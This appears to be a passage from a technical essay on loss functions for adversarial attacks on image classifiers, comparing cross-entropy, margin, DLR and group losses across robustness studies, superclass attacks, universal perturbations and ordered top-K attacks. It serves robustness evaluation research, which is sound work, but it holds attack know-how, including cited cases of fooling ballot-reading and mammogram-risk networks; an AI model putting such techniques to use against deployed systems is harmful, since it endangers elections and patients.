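The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels, so robust accuracy is undefined for them. Xie and colleagues instead measured relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the network's original prediction, right or wrong. For the top five ImageNet networks, relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on CC1M.

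The kind of image is a better explanation for this gap than the number of images, though they describe it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. Many web pictures don't clearly belong to any ImageNet class, so the network's prediction is likely to be uncertain and easy to change. The number of images can't be the cause, because AutoAttack on a random 10,000 of the CC1M images gave 16.3% to 17.6%, about as low as PMA's result on the full million.

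On the full million, PMA gave a relative robustness 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than PGD on CE. The comparison with the other losses seems to rest on far fewer images. All but one of its figures are multiples of 0.02%, as they would be for 5,000 images, and 718 seconds is far too short for 100 steps on a million. For what it's worth, the order there is much the same as on ImageNet:

| Network | CE | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | MIFPE | PMA | AutoAttack |
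|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 20.66 | 19.82 | 19.06 | 17.38 | 16.72 | 16.54 | 16.30 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 20.26 | 20.90 | 20.30 | 18.50 | 17.30 | 16.92 | 16.78 |
| Swin-B | 22.24 | 19.20 | 16.90 | 16.78 | 16.80 | 16.64 | 16.54 |

### The comparison behind AutoAttack

If the margin nearly always beats DLR, it may seem odd that AutoAttack uses DLR. The reason lies in the networks that Croce and Hein had to test in 2020. They compared CE, the margin and DLR on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, with 100 steps and five restarts. The average robust accuracies were:

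| Optimiser | CE | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step size | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

The margin loss and DLR perform equally well with a fixed step size, but DLR is ahead by almost a point on average with Auto-PGD. A few networks could account for that lead, since on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein chose DLR because its failures were less severe.

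Many of the 43 networks came from defences that interfered with gradients. The leading networks in the later study mostly use variants of adversarial training, which resist attacks without hiding the gradient, so DLR's greater reliability makes little difference on them. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar defence is closer to the situation in 2020, because the defence may interfere with gradients.

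The change of loss also accounts for only part of AutoAttack's advantage over CE. Against feature scattering, a defence by Zhang and Wang, Auto-PGD left robust accuracy at 64.42% with CE, 48.96% with untargeted DLR and 37.29% with DLR against nine targets. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and adding the targets lowered it by another 12. The untargeted DLR attack had five restarts while CE had one run, so the loss alone may account for somewhat less than 15 points.

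### Why a defence can change the order

A loss fails when a defence produces logits that the loss handles badly. The best-known problem is the scale of the logits, and the neural level sets defence is the extreme example. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that attackers should adapt the attack, including its loss, to each defence.

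Combining classifiers can also change the ranking of the losses. The one network on which MIFPE did worse than the probability margin is a defence that mixes the outputs of two ImageNet classifiers with a nonlinear formula, to get the accuracy of one and the robustness of the other. PGD reduced its accuracy to 67.55% with CE, 62.53% with MIFPE, 61.05% with DLR, 59.79% with the margin and 59.20% with the probability margin. MIFPE is normally the best of these five losses, but here it is the second worst. It sets one scale for the combined logits, which may not suit a mixture whose parts have very different scales.

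A similar mixture on CIFAR-10 has 68.06% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The figure fell to 67.07% when Xie and colleagues counted an image as wrong if any of 17 attacks succeeded on it. On the other nine CIFAR-10 networks, the same 17 attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.18 points more than AutoAttack did. The attacks therefore differ far more in which images they succeed on when the target is the mixture than when it is an ordinary network.

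CE works better than DLR against randomised defences, whose output varies from one run to the next. An image that is only just misclassified may therefore be classified correctly the next time. Croce and Hein attacked several such defences, in most cases averaging 20 gradients at each step to reduce the noise. CE gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR in all nine tests, by 0.6 to 5.4 points, although six of the nine reuse the adversarial examples from two attacks.

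Their explanation is that CE keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class after the first error. DLR stops doing so once the true class has fallen to third place, where the loss is flat. CE rewards more than a bare error, which is wasteful on an ordinary network but useful here.

Some defences make gradients much less useful to an attacker. A network by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 39.99% with CE and 31.27% with untargeted DLR, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. A better way of weighting the logits can't make up for a gradient that carries so little information.

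### A classifier with two classes

The ballot study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, is an unusually clean test of what goes wrong with CE. Its networks classify small greyscale images of the bubbles beside candidates' names as filled in or blank. An attacker who controls a ballot printer adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the networks count them as votes.

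CaiT, a transformer with 57 million parameters, was the network that CE could not bring to 0%, even with an unlimited budget. The researchers then switched to what they call a modified DLR. The ordinary DLR needs at least three classes and a bubble has only two, so their version is the plain margin.

With two classes, CE and the margin should be equally strong. If M is the margin, then

CE = log(1 + exp(M))

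∇ₓCE = p_m · ∇ₓM

where p_m is the probability of the wrong class. That probability is positive, so both gradients have the same signs and PGD takes the same steps. CE also rises whenever M does, so Auto-PGD makes the same decisions about when to halve its step size.

There is only one wrong class, so the earlier explanations that involve several cannot apply. Unless the two runs differed in some other setting, the remaining explanation is rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + exp(M) rounds to exactly 1 once the true class leads by about 17, and the loss is then zero. If the attack shrinks the lead from 40 to 20, the computed CE stays at zero. Because the loss has not improved, Auto-PGD halves its step size and returns to its starting point.

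The same study also shows that rankings from digital images may not hold on paper. It tested 144,000 altered bubbles that had been printed and scanned. Attacks with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets worked best on the digital images, but ℓ1 and ℓ2 worked best on paper, depending on the network. The study compared budgets, and nobody has yet shown whether printing also changes the ranking of the losses.

### Logits on a random scale

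Neural level sets and CaiT have a fixed scale, which an attacker can measure and correct. *Random Logit Scaling* draws a new scale for every query, uniformly between 0.5 and 10 in one of its two main versions and between 0.5 and 1,000 in the other.

Without the defence, Square Attack succeeded on every image against a CIFAR-10 network. Its success rate fell to 59.85% with the narrow range and 43.05% with the wide one, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. On ImageNet, the attacks that still succeeded against the wide range needed 14 queries on average, compared with 74 on the undefended network. The loss contributes little to such quick successes because it guides so few queries.

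Multiplying all the logits by a positive factor f leaves a good deal intact:

| Quantity | After scaling |
|---|---|
| Predicted class and order of the classes | unchanged |
| Sign of the margin | unchanged |
| Size of the margin | multiplied by f |
| Ratio of two probabilities, p_i / p_j | raised to the power f |
| Ratio of two logit gaps, as in DLR | unchanged |

*Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that its defence does little against attacks that use only the network's predicted class, though these attacks usually take many more queries.

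An attacker who uses the scores can query the same image several times and average the answers. With the narrow range, the success rate of Square Attack rose from 40% with one query per image to 55% with ten and 74% with 100. Averaging is slow because the standard deviation of the factor is 52% of its mean. After 100 queries, the average margin still has a standard error of about 5%, which makes it hard to tell whether one small change to the image made the margin better or worse, as Square Attack requires.

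DLR cancels the factor, and the defence returns the scaled logits themselves, so DLR would need only one query per image. The paper tests no loss of this kind, so its results are an upper bound on the defence's robustness. DLR would be harder to use if the network returned only rounded probabilities, because a factor of several hundred would make most of them round to zero.

The ranking would change again for a white-box attacker. Plain PGD on the margin would take the same steps as without the defence, while CE would often underflow at the larger factors. Auto-PGD on the margin might also perform poorly, because it compares loss values between steps, and those values would now vary randomly.

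## Differences between groups of logits

Most of the attacks so far succeed if they change the prediction from Persian cat to Siamese cat, but this change may be useless to the attacker. Kumano and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can confuse the two breeds without consequence, but may cause an accident if it mistakes a cat for a 120 km/h minimum speed sign. To cause the second error, the attacker has to move the prediction out of a whole group of classes, or superclass, which in the running example is the three cats.

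With S for the group, the margin for this goal is

M_S = max_{i∉S} z_i − max_{i∈S} z_i

M_S is positive exactly when the prediction lies outside the group. The strongest class outside the cats is truck, so M_S = 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0. The ordinary margin is −0.5, because a change to Siamese cat is enough to make it positive. PGD can also change a pixel in opposite directions under the two margins. Under the ordinary margin, it brightens the example pixel from earlier sections, because this raises the Siamese logit faster than the Persian one. Under M_S, it darkens the pixel, because only the fall in the Persian logit affects M_S.

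To move a prediction into a group T, the attacker can use the same formula with S as the set of all classes outside T, since the prediction enters T when it leaves that set. If there are only two groups, leaving one means entering the other. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) mentions such a case, a data set whose 365 scene classes divide into 60 private and 305 non-private ones. With more groups, entering a particular one is harder than leaving the original. For example, a cat image classified as a sofa has left the group of cats but has not entered the group of road signs.

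### Where ordinary attacks end up

In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) define a hierarchical adversarial example as an altered image that moves a correct prediction into a different superclass. They found that ordinary attacks often fail to produce one. On CIFAR-10, whose two superclasses are animals and vehicles, 76% to 80% of the errors after 20 steps of untargeted PGD were still in the correct superclass, compared with about 47% if the wrong class were picked at random.

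On CIFAR-100, which has 20 superclasses of five classes each, the paper puts the share at 37% to 39%, but the accuracies it reports elsewhere imply only 20% to 25%. Both ranges are far above the 4% that random errors would give.

Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 groups, one of which contains 130 dog classes. They attacked 390 dog images with BIM, an older attack related to PGD, and the network classified 336 of them as another breed of dog. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes the same pattern in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where PGD mostly makes the network confuse cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another.

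A loss that is better at causing ordinary errors can be worse at moving predictions out of the true superclass. Kumano and colleagues measured superclass accuracy, the share of images whose predicted class belongs to the right superclass. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, it was 76.5% without an attack, 43.1% under untargeted CE and 47.6% under the ordinary margin. The margin probably does worse because it raises the logit of only one wrong class, which is often in the same superclass as the true class.

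### The log-odds of a group

The network's probability for the whole group is the sum over its members, P_S = Σ_{i∈S} p_i. Dividing this by the probability of everything else cancels the softmax denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

log( P_S / (1 − P_S) ) = LSE_{i∈S} z_i − LSE_{i∉S} z_i

where LSE is LogSumExp. This is the log-odds of the group. For the cats it is 4.555 − 1.474, or about 3.08, which means odds of 22 to 1 in favour of some cat. The attacker wants it to fall, so the attack loss is its negative, −3.08.

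The derivative of LSE with respect to one of its logits is that logit's softmax probability within the set. The weights of the attack loss are therefore

- −p_i / P_S for a class inside the group
- p_i / (1 − P_S) for a class outside it

The weights inside the group always add up to −1 and those outside it to 1, however confident the network is. In the cat group, the weights are −0.574 for Persian, −0.348 for Siamese and −0.078 for tabby. Outside the group, they are 0.622 for truck and 0.378 for speed sign.

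A more obvious choice would be −log P_S, which is cross-entropy with the superclass as the label. If G is the log-odds attack loss, then −log P_S = log(1 + exp(G)), and its gradient is (1 − P_S) times the gradient of G. The two losses normally produce the same PGD steps, because the factor 1 − P_S matters only if it rounds to zero. This can happen on a very confident network, and computing G directly from the logits avoids it.

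The sign of G doesn't reliably show whether the attack has succeeded. Suppose the attack brings the logits to 3.0 for Persian cat, 2.9 for Siamese cat, 1.0 for tabby cat, 3.1 for truck and 0 for speed sign. The network outputs "truck", although the three cats together have 64% of the probability and G is −0.57. The opposite can happen when there are many classes outside the group. If Persian cat has 30% and 95 other classes share the remaining 70% evenly, G is positive but the network still predicts Persian cat.

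LSE is at least the maximum of its logits and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of logits. G can therefore be lower than M_S by up to the logarithm of the number of classes in the group, or higher by up to the logarithm of the number of classes outside it. For a CIFAR-100 superclass, these limits are 1.61 and 4.55.

### Max, sum and LogSumExp

Kumano and colleagues built 15 losses by combining three ways of summarising the group with several quantities to summarise. Most of them set the group against only the strongest class outside it, m. With logits, the three families are

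- max: z_m − max_{i∈S} z_i
- sum: z_m − Σ_{i∈S} z_i
- LSE: z_m − LSE_{i∈S} z_i

The max version is M_S. Each family also has versions built from probabilities p_i, weighted logits p_i·z_i, or cross-entropy instead of logits. The summed weighted margin is p_m·z_m − Σ_{i∈S} p_i·z_i, and summed CE is the sum of −log p_i over the group. The next table gives the value and class weights of six losses on the cat photograph.

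| | Log-odds | Max | LSE | Sum | Summed weighted margin | Summed CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −3.08 | −3.00 | −3.55 | −8.50 | −3.48 | 4.30 |
| Persian cat (true) | −0.574 | −1 | −0.574 | −1 | −0.833 | 0.647 |
| Siamese cat | −0.348 | 0 | −0.348 | −1 | −0.339 | −0.001 |
| Tabby cat | −0.078 | 0 | −0.078 | −1 | 0.036 | −0.777 |
| Truck | 0.622 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Speed sign | 0.378 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
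| Sum of the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.93 | 0 |
| Example pixel | −0.84 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −0.20 | −1.31 | 2.20 |

LSE avoids two problems with the plain sum. First, as the second-to-last row shows, lowering every logit by 1 changes no prediction but raises the plain-sum loss by 2, or by 4 with a CIFAR-100 superclass of five. PGD can therefore use its perturbation budget on changes that achieve nothing. Second, the plain sum pushes tabby cat down as hard as Persian cat, even though tabby cat is two points behind.

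### Why summed cross-entropy fails

If raising the cross-entropy of one class makes the network abandon that class, then raising the sum over all the cats should make it abandon every cat. The gradient shows why this reasoning fails. Writing n for the size of the group,

Σ_{i∈S} −log p_i = −Σ_{i∈S} z_i + n · LSE_{all j} z_j

∂/∂z_j = n · p_j − 1[j ∈ S]

Each term lowers the logit of its own class and raises the logits of all other classes, including the other cats. The Persian logit is therefore lowered by one term and raised by the other two. Its net weight is 3 × 0.549 − 1 = 0.65, so the attack raises a logit it is meant to lower. Almost all of the downward push goes to the tabby cat logit.

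In general, for a group of n classes, the attack raises any member whose probability is above 1/n. For a superclass of five, that means any class above 20%, which usually includes the correct one.

The maximum of summed CE is no better than its gradient. If the Persian logit rises from 4 to 10 and the others stay the same, the network becomes almost certain of the right answer, but summed CE still rises from 4.3 to 14.5 because the Siamese and tabby probabilities fall sharply. Replacing the sum with LSE is worse because LSE emphasises the largest cross-entropy, which belongs to the least likely cat. On the photograph, the LSE version raises both the Persian logit (0.449) and the Siamese logit (0.169).

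Another version adds up the logits in each superclass and then applies the softmax to the totals. The cats' logits total 9.5 and the other two classes' logits total 1.5, a gap of 8, so the cats' probability is 0.9997 instead of the true 0.956. Kumano and colleagues attribute this version's poor results to the loss saturating, because the probability reaches 1 too early and the gradient vanishes.

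Group size is probably part of the explanation, along with saturation, because the totals depend on it. Adding 100 to every logit changes no prediction, but it adds 300 to the total of the three cat logits and only 200 to the total of the other two. Group size can't matter on CIFAR-100, where every superclass has five members, but it can on ImageNet.

### One step, ten steps, a hundred

Kumano and colleagues tested all 15 losses with PGD at a budget of 8/255. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and 558 superclasses, which have 1.79 classes on average. These are superclass accuracies for the two adversarially trained networks:

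| Loss | CIFAR-100, 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | ImageNet, 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max of logits | 51.8 | 33.5 | 28.2 | 47.1 | 29.9 | 24.5 |
| LSE of logits | 51.2 | 33.1 | 27.8 | 47.1 | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| Sum of logits | 57.4 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| −log P_S | 52.6 | 33.1 | 27.1 | 49.0 | 31.0 | 23.7 |
| Summed probability margin | 52.0 | 32.7 | 27.1 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
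| Summed weighted margin | 55.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 48.1 | 28.8 | 21.7 |
| Softmax of summed logits | 62.4 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 58.7 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| Summed CE | 73.2 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 37.2 |

Without an attack, the figures are 76.5% for CIFAR-100 and 64.2% for ImageNet. Summed CE lowers the CIFAR-100 figure by only 4.4 points, even with 100 steps, and is far weaker than ordinary CE on the true class alone. It works better on ImageNet because many superclasses there contain a single class, for which summed CE is the same as ordinary CE. At least 116 of the 558 superclasses must be like this, since 558 groups of two or more would need at least 1,116 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

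The best loss depends on the number of steps. On CIFAR-100, LSE of logits is the strongest with one step, the summed probability margin with ten, and the summed weighted margin with 100. The weights for the cat photograph suggest why the weighted margin does best with 100 steps. At the start, it mostly lowers the cat logits and barely raises the truck logit. Truck's weight then grows with its probability, so the attack raises truck more strongly later, much like attacks that start with CE and switch to a margin.

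Kumano and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the max family over many steps to oscillation. If a step lowers the Persian logit from 4.0 to 3.4 but raises the Siamese logit from 3.5 to 3.9, the next step targets the Siamese logit and may raise the Persian logit again. With logits, oscillation seems to weaken the attack only slightly. After 100 steps, LSE, which lowers all the cat logits at once, is only 0.4 points stronger than max on CIFAR-100 and is 0.1 points weaker on ImageNet.

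Using the max instead of the sum weakens the attack more when the margin is computed on probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the max version of the probability margin leaves 32.3% and the summed version 27.1%. The loss p_truck − p_Persian also raises the Siamese cat logit, because that logit appears in the softmax denominator. The Siamese logit gets a weight of 0.174 and the truck logit only 0.042, so the attack raises Siamese cat about four times as strongly as truck, the class it should be raising.

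On networks without adversarial training, the max, sum and LSE of logits all reduce superclass accuracy to zero in 100 steps, as does the summed weighted margin. The versions that use only probabilities leave it at 3% to 11%, probably because their gradients vanish on the images where the network is most confident.

### Trying every outside class

The alternative to a group loss is to run a separate targeted attack toward each class outside the group. This is Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack with fewer targets. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues introduced it for superclasses. They use a targeted cross-entropy loss for each outside class in turn and stop at the first success. Kumano and colleagues start with the outside class that has the highest logit, which finds the same errors sooner.

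| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Minutes | ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted CE | 43.1 | 2 | 26.1 | 2 |
| Summed weighted margin | 26.3 | 1 | 21.7 | 2 |
| Best outside class only | 28.2 | 1 | 27.5 | 2 |
| Best three | 26.1 | 4 | 22.5 | 6 |
| Best five | 25.7 | 7 | 21.9 | 9 |
| All, best first | 25.4 | 138 | 20.6 | 1,530 |
| All, in numerical order | 25.4 | 170 | 20.6 | 2,030 |

The group loss comes within about a point of the exhaustive attack in a small fraction of the time. On CIFAR-100, it takes less time than untargeted CE because every attack stops once the prediction has left the superclass. The comparison makes the group loss look slightly better than it is, since Kumano and colleagues chose it from 15 candidates by its results on these same images.

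They advise against long target lists in routine evaluation because few researchers could run them. On CIFAR-100, five targets close two-thirds of the remaining gap in seven minutes. On ImageNet, five targets with CE are slightly weaker than the group loss, but with the logit margin they reach 21.2% in eight minutes.

An attack that is too weak can rank defences in the wrong order. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network on untargeted attacks and another on attacks aimed at random classes outside the true superclass. Under untargeted PGD, the second network looked more robust, with a superclass accuracy of 41.3% compared with 37.8%. When they targeted every class outside the true superclass on 1,000 images, the second network was less robust, at 22.1% compared with 24.6%.

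### Should the attack raise one outside class or all of them?

Most of Kumano and colleagues' group losses compare the group with a single outside class. They argue that raising several outside classes has no advantage, because only one class needs to have the highest logit. Their results for LSE of logits and −log P_S allow a test of this. Under both losses, PGD lowers each class inside the group in proportion to its probability. The losses differ in direction only outside the group, where LSE of logits raises just the strongest class and −log P_S raises every class in proportion to its probability.

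With one step, raising a single class is better by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on ImageNet. With ten steps, the two losses tie on CIFAR-100, and raising a single class is better by 0.8 points on ImageNet. With 100 steps, raising all the outside classes is better by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on ImageNet. The argument therefore holds for short attacks but not for long ones, at least on these two networks. A long attack has enough steps to identify which outside class it can reach, and raising only the currently highest-scoring one may commit it to a class too early.

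By contrast, *Opportunistic Target Selection* found that random-search attacks did better once they had committed to one target. An untargeted attack whose loss depends only on the true class can drift between rival classes, which the paper calls "class drift". Random-search attacks have no gradient to show them how to raise several rivals at once. A random change that helps one rival may hurt another, so a loss that rewards progress towards any of them gives little guidance.

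### The semantic adversarial loss

Shamsabadi and colleagues published a group loss two years before Kumano and colleagues. With the sign turned so that larger is better for the attacker, their semantic adversarial loss is

L = max_{i∉S} z_i − Σ_{i∈S} max(z_i, 0)

This loss is the sum of logits with the negative ones left out, so on the cat photograph it is also −8.5. A class has a weight of −1 until its logit falls to zero, and a weight of 0 below that. This matters in a group of 130 dogs because the attack doesn't keep lowering the logits of breeds that are already far behind.

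However, the cut-off at zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 5 from every logit on the photograph leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes all the logits negative, so the cat logits get no weight. The loss relies on the network's logits being spread around zero.

Their attack, FilterFool, trains a small network on each image to imitate a photo filter, such as one that sharpens detail, while also maximising this loss. These are success rates against ResNet-50, in percent, on 3,000 images:

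| Attack | New label | New group |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, untargeted | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 35.8 |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| FilterFool, detail filters | 100.0 | 100.0 |

DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary, so it is even more likely than BIM to stop at a similar class. FilterFool makes much larger changes to the image, so a comparison with it does not isolate the effect of the loss. A fairer comparison is between FilterFool and a version that differs only in using the ordinary margin. With one of the detail filters, the true label was still among ResNet-50's top five predictions for 81.4% of images after attacks with the ordinary margin, and for 2.6% after attacks with the group loss. Lowering the whole group keeps the true class from remaining a close second.

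### Distant targets and hierarchies

The least-likely-class attack achieves most of the effect without a group loss. It works well because ResNet-50 had no adversarial training, so the attack could reach even the least likely class. On a robust network, a distant target is a poor choice. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses language models to rank targets by their similarity to the true class, and treats the least similar ones as the hardest. Kumano and colleagues' ordering is more practical for an attacker with a small budget. It excludes the classes in the group and starts with the highest-logit class outside it.

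A distant target makes more sense when the attacker can't see the victim's classes. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) trains a substitute classifier with a few coarse labels. A text that only narrowly changes the substitute's prediction may not change the victim's, so the attack targets the farthest label. It prioritizes the words whose removal most increases that label's probability.

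Other recent work uses the hierarchy outside the loss. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), an attack succeeds only if the new label falls outside a broader category from WordNet, a database of word meanings. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the hierarchy in the budget, by making the measured threat of a change depend on the WordNet distance between classes.

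A loss can also include several levels of the hierarchy at once. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues tried the simplest form, −log p_y − log P_S, in adversarial training. The resulting network was no more robust at the superclass level than one trained with ordinary CE. The weights on the cat photograph suggest why:

| Class | −log p_y | −log P_S | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat (true) | −0.451 | −0.025 | −0.476 |
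| Siamese cat | 0.333 | −0.015 | 0.318 |
| Tabby cat | 0.074 | −0.003 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| Speed sign | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.033 |

The network already assigns a 96% probability to the cat classes combined, so the group term is small and the first term dominates. Two-thirds of the upward push on the logits still goes to Siamese cat. Using the log-odds in place of −log P_S would fix the imbalance, because its weights don't shrink as P_S approaches 1.

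The most recent group loss is also a sum over levels. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, work with CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. A superclass such as "canine" has its own description and therefore its own score, so nobody has to add up the scores of its members. The attack maximises

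Σ_l (1 − l/(L + 1)) · CE_l

where CE_l is the cross-entropy at level l, level 0 holds the original classes, and L is 5 on ImageNet. The original classes have a weight of 1 and the most general level has 1/6.

Dong and colleagues found that earlier CLIP defences, which trained only on attacks against the original classes, had poor robust accuracy when the attack targeted superclasses one level up. Training on the multi-level attack gave an average robust accuracy of 44.3% over 15 data sets at a budget of 1/255, or 45.4% with five different hierarchies, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method. These averages are for the original classes, and the method also changes how the network measures the distance between images and texts, so they don't show how much the loss itself contributes.

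### Attacking the superclass network alone

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues also built a classifier in which one network gives the superclass probabilities and 20 others, one per superclass, give the probabilities of the classes within each superclass. The final probability of a class is its probability within its superclass multiplied by the probability of that superclass. An attacker could target the superclass network alone, with 19 wrong superclasses to try, or the whole system, with 95 wrong classes to try.

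In the version with standard adversarial training, the first attack reduced superclass accuracy to 29.96% and the second reduced it to 24.40%. The first used 20 steps per target and the second used 200, but even with 20 steps the second reduced accuracy to 25.8%. The extra targets may account for some of the gap.

Another likely cause is that the most probable group doesn't always contain the most probable class. An attack on the superclass network has to make another superclass more probable than all the cats combined, while an attack on the full system only has to split the cats' probability among several breeds until one truck class is more probable than each of them. The advantage of attacking the full system depends on the network, though. With TRADES training, the two attacks were within half a point of each other, and without adversarial training, the attack on the superclass network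 was stronger, leaving 0% compared with 3.3%.

### One perturbation for a chosen group of images

A group can also define which images an attack should affect. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every image. It usually causes errors in all classes, which makes it easy to notice. In *CD-UAP* (short for "class discriminative universal adversarial perturbation"), Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) looked for universal perturbations that make a network fail on only some classes.

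Their attack uses a different loss for each set of images. In the attacker's sign, it maximises

L = average of min(M, 0) over the attacked classes − average of CE over the other classes

where M and CE are the ordinary margin and cross-entropy, calculated with the network's original prediction as the label. The first term pushes attacked images towards an error, and the second keeps the other images' predictions where they are. Half of every training batch comes from each set. When Zhang and colleagues sampled evenly from all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 instead, the five attacked classes made up only a twentieth of each batch, and their accuracy fell by just 8 points.

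They compared several combinations on a ResNet-56. Its accuracy before the attack was 65.2% on the five attacked classes and 70.4% on the rest. The table shows how many points each figure fell:

| Loss on attacked classes | Loss on other classes | Fall, attacked | Fall, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin capped at zero | none | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| CE | CE | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit of the original class | CE | 63.4 | 47.1 |
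| Margin capped at zero | CE | 48.8 | 17.3 |

Images left out of the optimisation are not protected, and including them helps little if the loss on the attacked images has no cap. CE and the plain logit keep rewarding changes to images that are already misclassified, which competes with the term that protects the other images. The capped margin loss becomes constant once an attacked image is misclassified, so further optimisation goes towards the images that are not yet classified as intended. This cap corresponds to setting κ = 0 in Carlini and Wagner's loss, which suits this setting because a larger margin on the attacked images makes the others harder to protect.

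The capped margin was also stronger when the attack targeted every class, leaving none to protect. On ResNet-152, a universal perturbation changed 90.2% of predictions with the capped margin and 86.8% with CE.

Attacking each CIFAR-100 superclass in turn lowered accuracy on that superclass by an average of 34 points more than on the other classes. The difference ranged from 7 points for flowers to 55 for large outdoor scenes. Two arbitrary sets of five classes gave differences of 32 and 25 points, so a common theme helps only a little, if at all. Attacking two superclasses at once reduced the average difference to 26 points.

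On ImageNet, the results depended heavily on both the network and the target group. With aircraft as the target, ResNet-152 lost 78.7 points on the group and 16.1 on everything else. With space objects as the target, VGG-16 lost 20.0 points on the group and 18.5 on everything else, so the perturbation hardly discriminated between the two.

In all these tests, any error on an attacked image counts, including classifying a rose as a tulip. To make the network classify flowers as something other than flowers, the attacker would have to replace M with M_S in the first term, a combination that Zhang and colleagues did not test.

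## Fixing several predictions at once

The attacks described so far concern only the network's top prediction. Many systems also use lower-ranked classes, for example by passing on the five best candidates. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu checked where the true class ranked after Carlini and Wagner's attack made ResNet-50 output a chosen label. With the longest runs, the attack succeeded on every image, but the true class was still among the top five for 87% of them, and its average rank was 2.6.

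In an ordered top-K attack, the attacker chooses K wrong classes and the order in which they should appear at the top of the ranking. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) illustrates why someone might want this with a tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. If the top three predictions for a high-risk patient become moderate, low and minimal, the list looks consistent. An attack that controls only the first place might leave "very high risk" in second, which could make a doctor suspicious.

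### A chain of inequalities

Let t_1, …, t_K be the attacker's list and C the number of classes. The attack succeeds if

z_t1 > z_t2 > … > z_tK > z_j for every class j not on the list

This requires C − 1 inequalities to hold, whatever the list's length K. With K = 1, they all compare the target with another class, so raising the target's logit helps satisfy every one. With K = 20, 19 of them compare two targets, and raising one target's logit can push it past another target that should rank higher.

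Zhang and Wu extend the Carlini-Wagner margin to this goal. For each i from 1 to K, they compare the weakest of the first i targets with the strongest of all the other classes. In the attacker's sign, the loss is

L = −Σ_{i=1..K} max(0, max_{j∉{t_1,…,t_i}} z_j − min_{j∈{t_1,…,t_i}} z_j)

With K = 1, this loss is the targeted margin with κ = 0. Apart from ties, L is zero when the ranking is right and negative otherwise. Suppose the attacker wants the model to rank truck first and speed sign second for the cat photograph. Persian cat leads truck by 3.0 and speed sign by 3.5, so L = −6.5. The weights are −2 for Persian cat, 1 for truck, 1 for speed sign and 0 for the other two cats.

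### Adversarial distillation

Zhang and Wu's second loss replaces the inequalities with a complete set of target probabilities. They call the method adversarial distillation, after distillation, the technique of training one network to imitate another's probabilities. Their method has three steps.

1. Give the first target a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on, in steps of 0.3.
2. Give every other class a logit equal to its average similarity to the targets, measured between word embeddings of the class names. This is at most about 1.
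3. Apply the softmax to get a target distribution P, and minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to the network's probabilities p.

The attack loss is therefore

L = −Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / P_i)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the list of truck and speed sign, ignoring word similarity, P gives truck 57.4%, speed sign 42.6% and each cat about 0.003%.

Like Carlini and Wagner's own attack, both attacks have no fixed budget and minimise the size of the change minus a constant times L. A run of "9 × 30" steps tries nine values of the constant for 30 steps each. These are Zhang and Wu's results for random targets on ResNet-50, with success rates in percent and the average ℓ2 length of the successful changes:

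| K | Steps | Margin, success | Margin, ℓ2 | Distillation, success | Distillation, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 30 | 99.9 | 1.27 | 99.9 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 9 × 30 | 29.3 | 7.94 | 80.7 | 5.13 |
| 5 | 9 × 1,000 | 100 | 2.16 | 100 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 9 × 30 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 8.18 |
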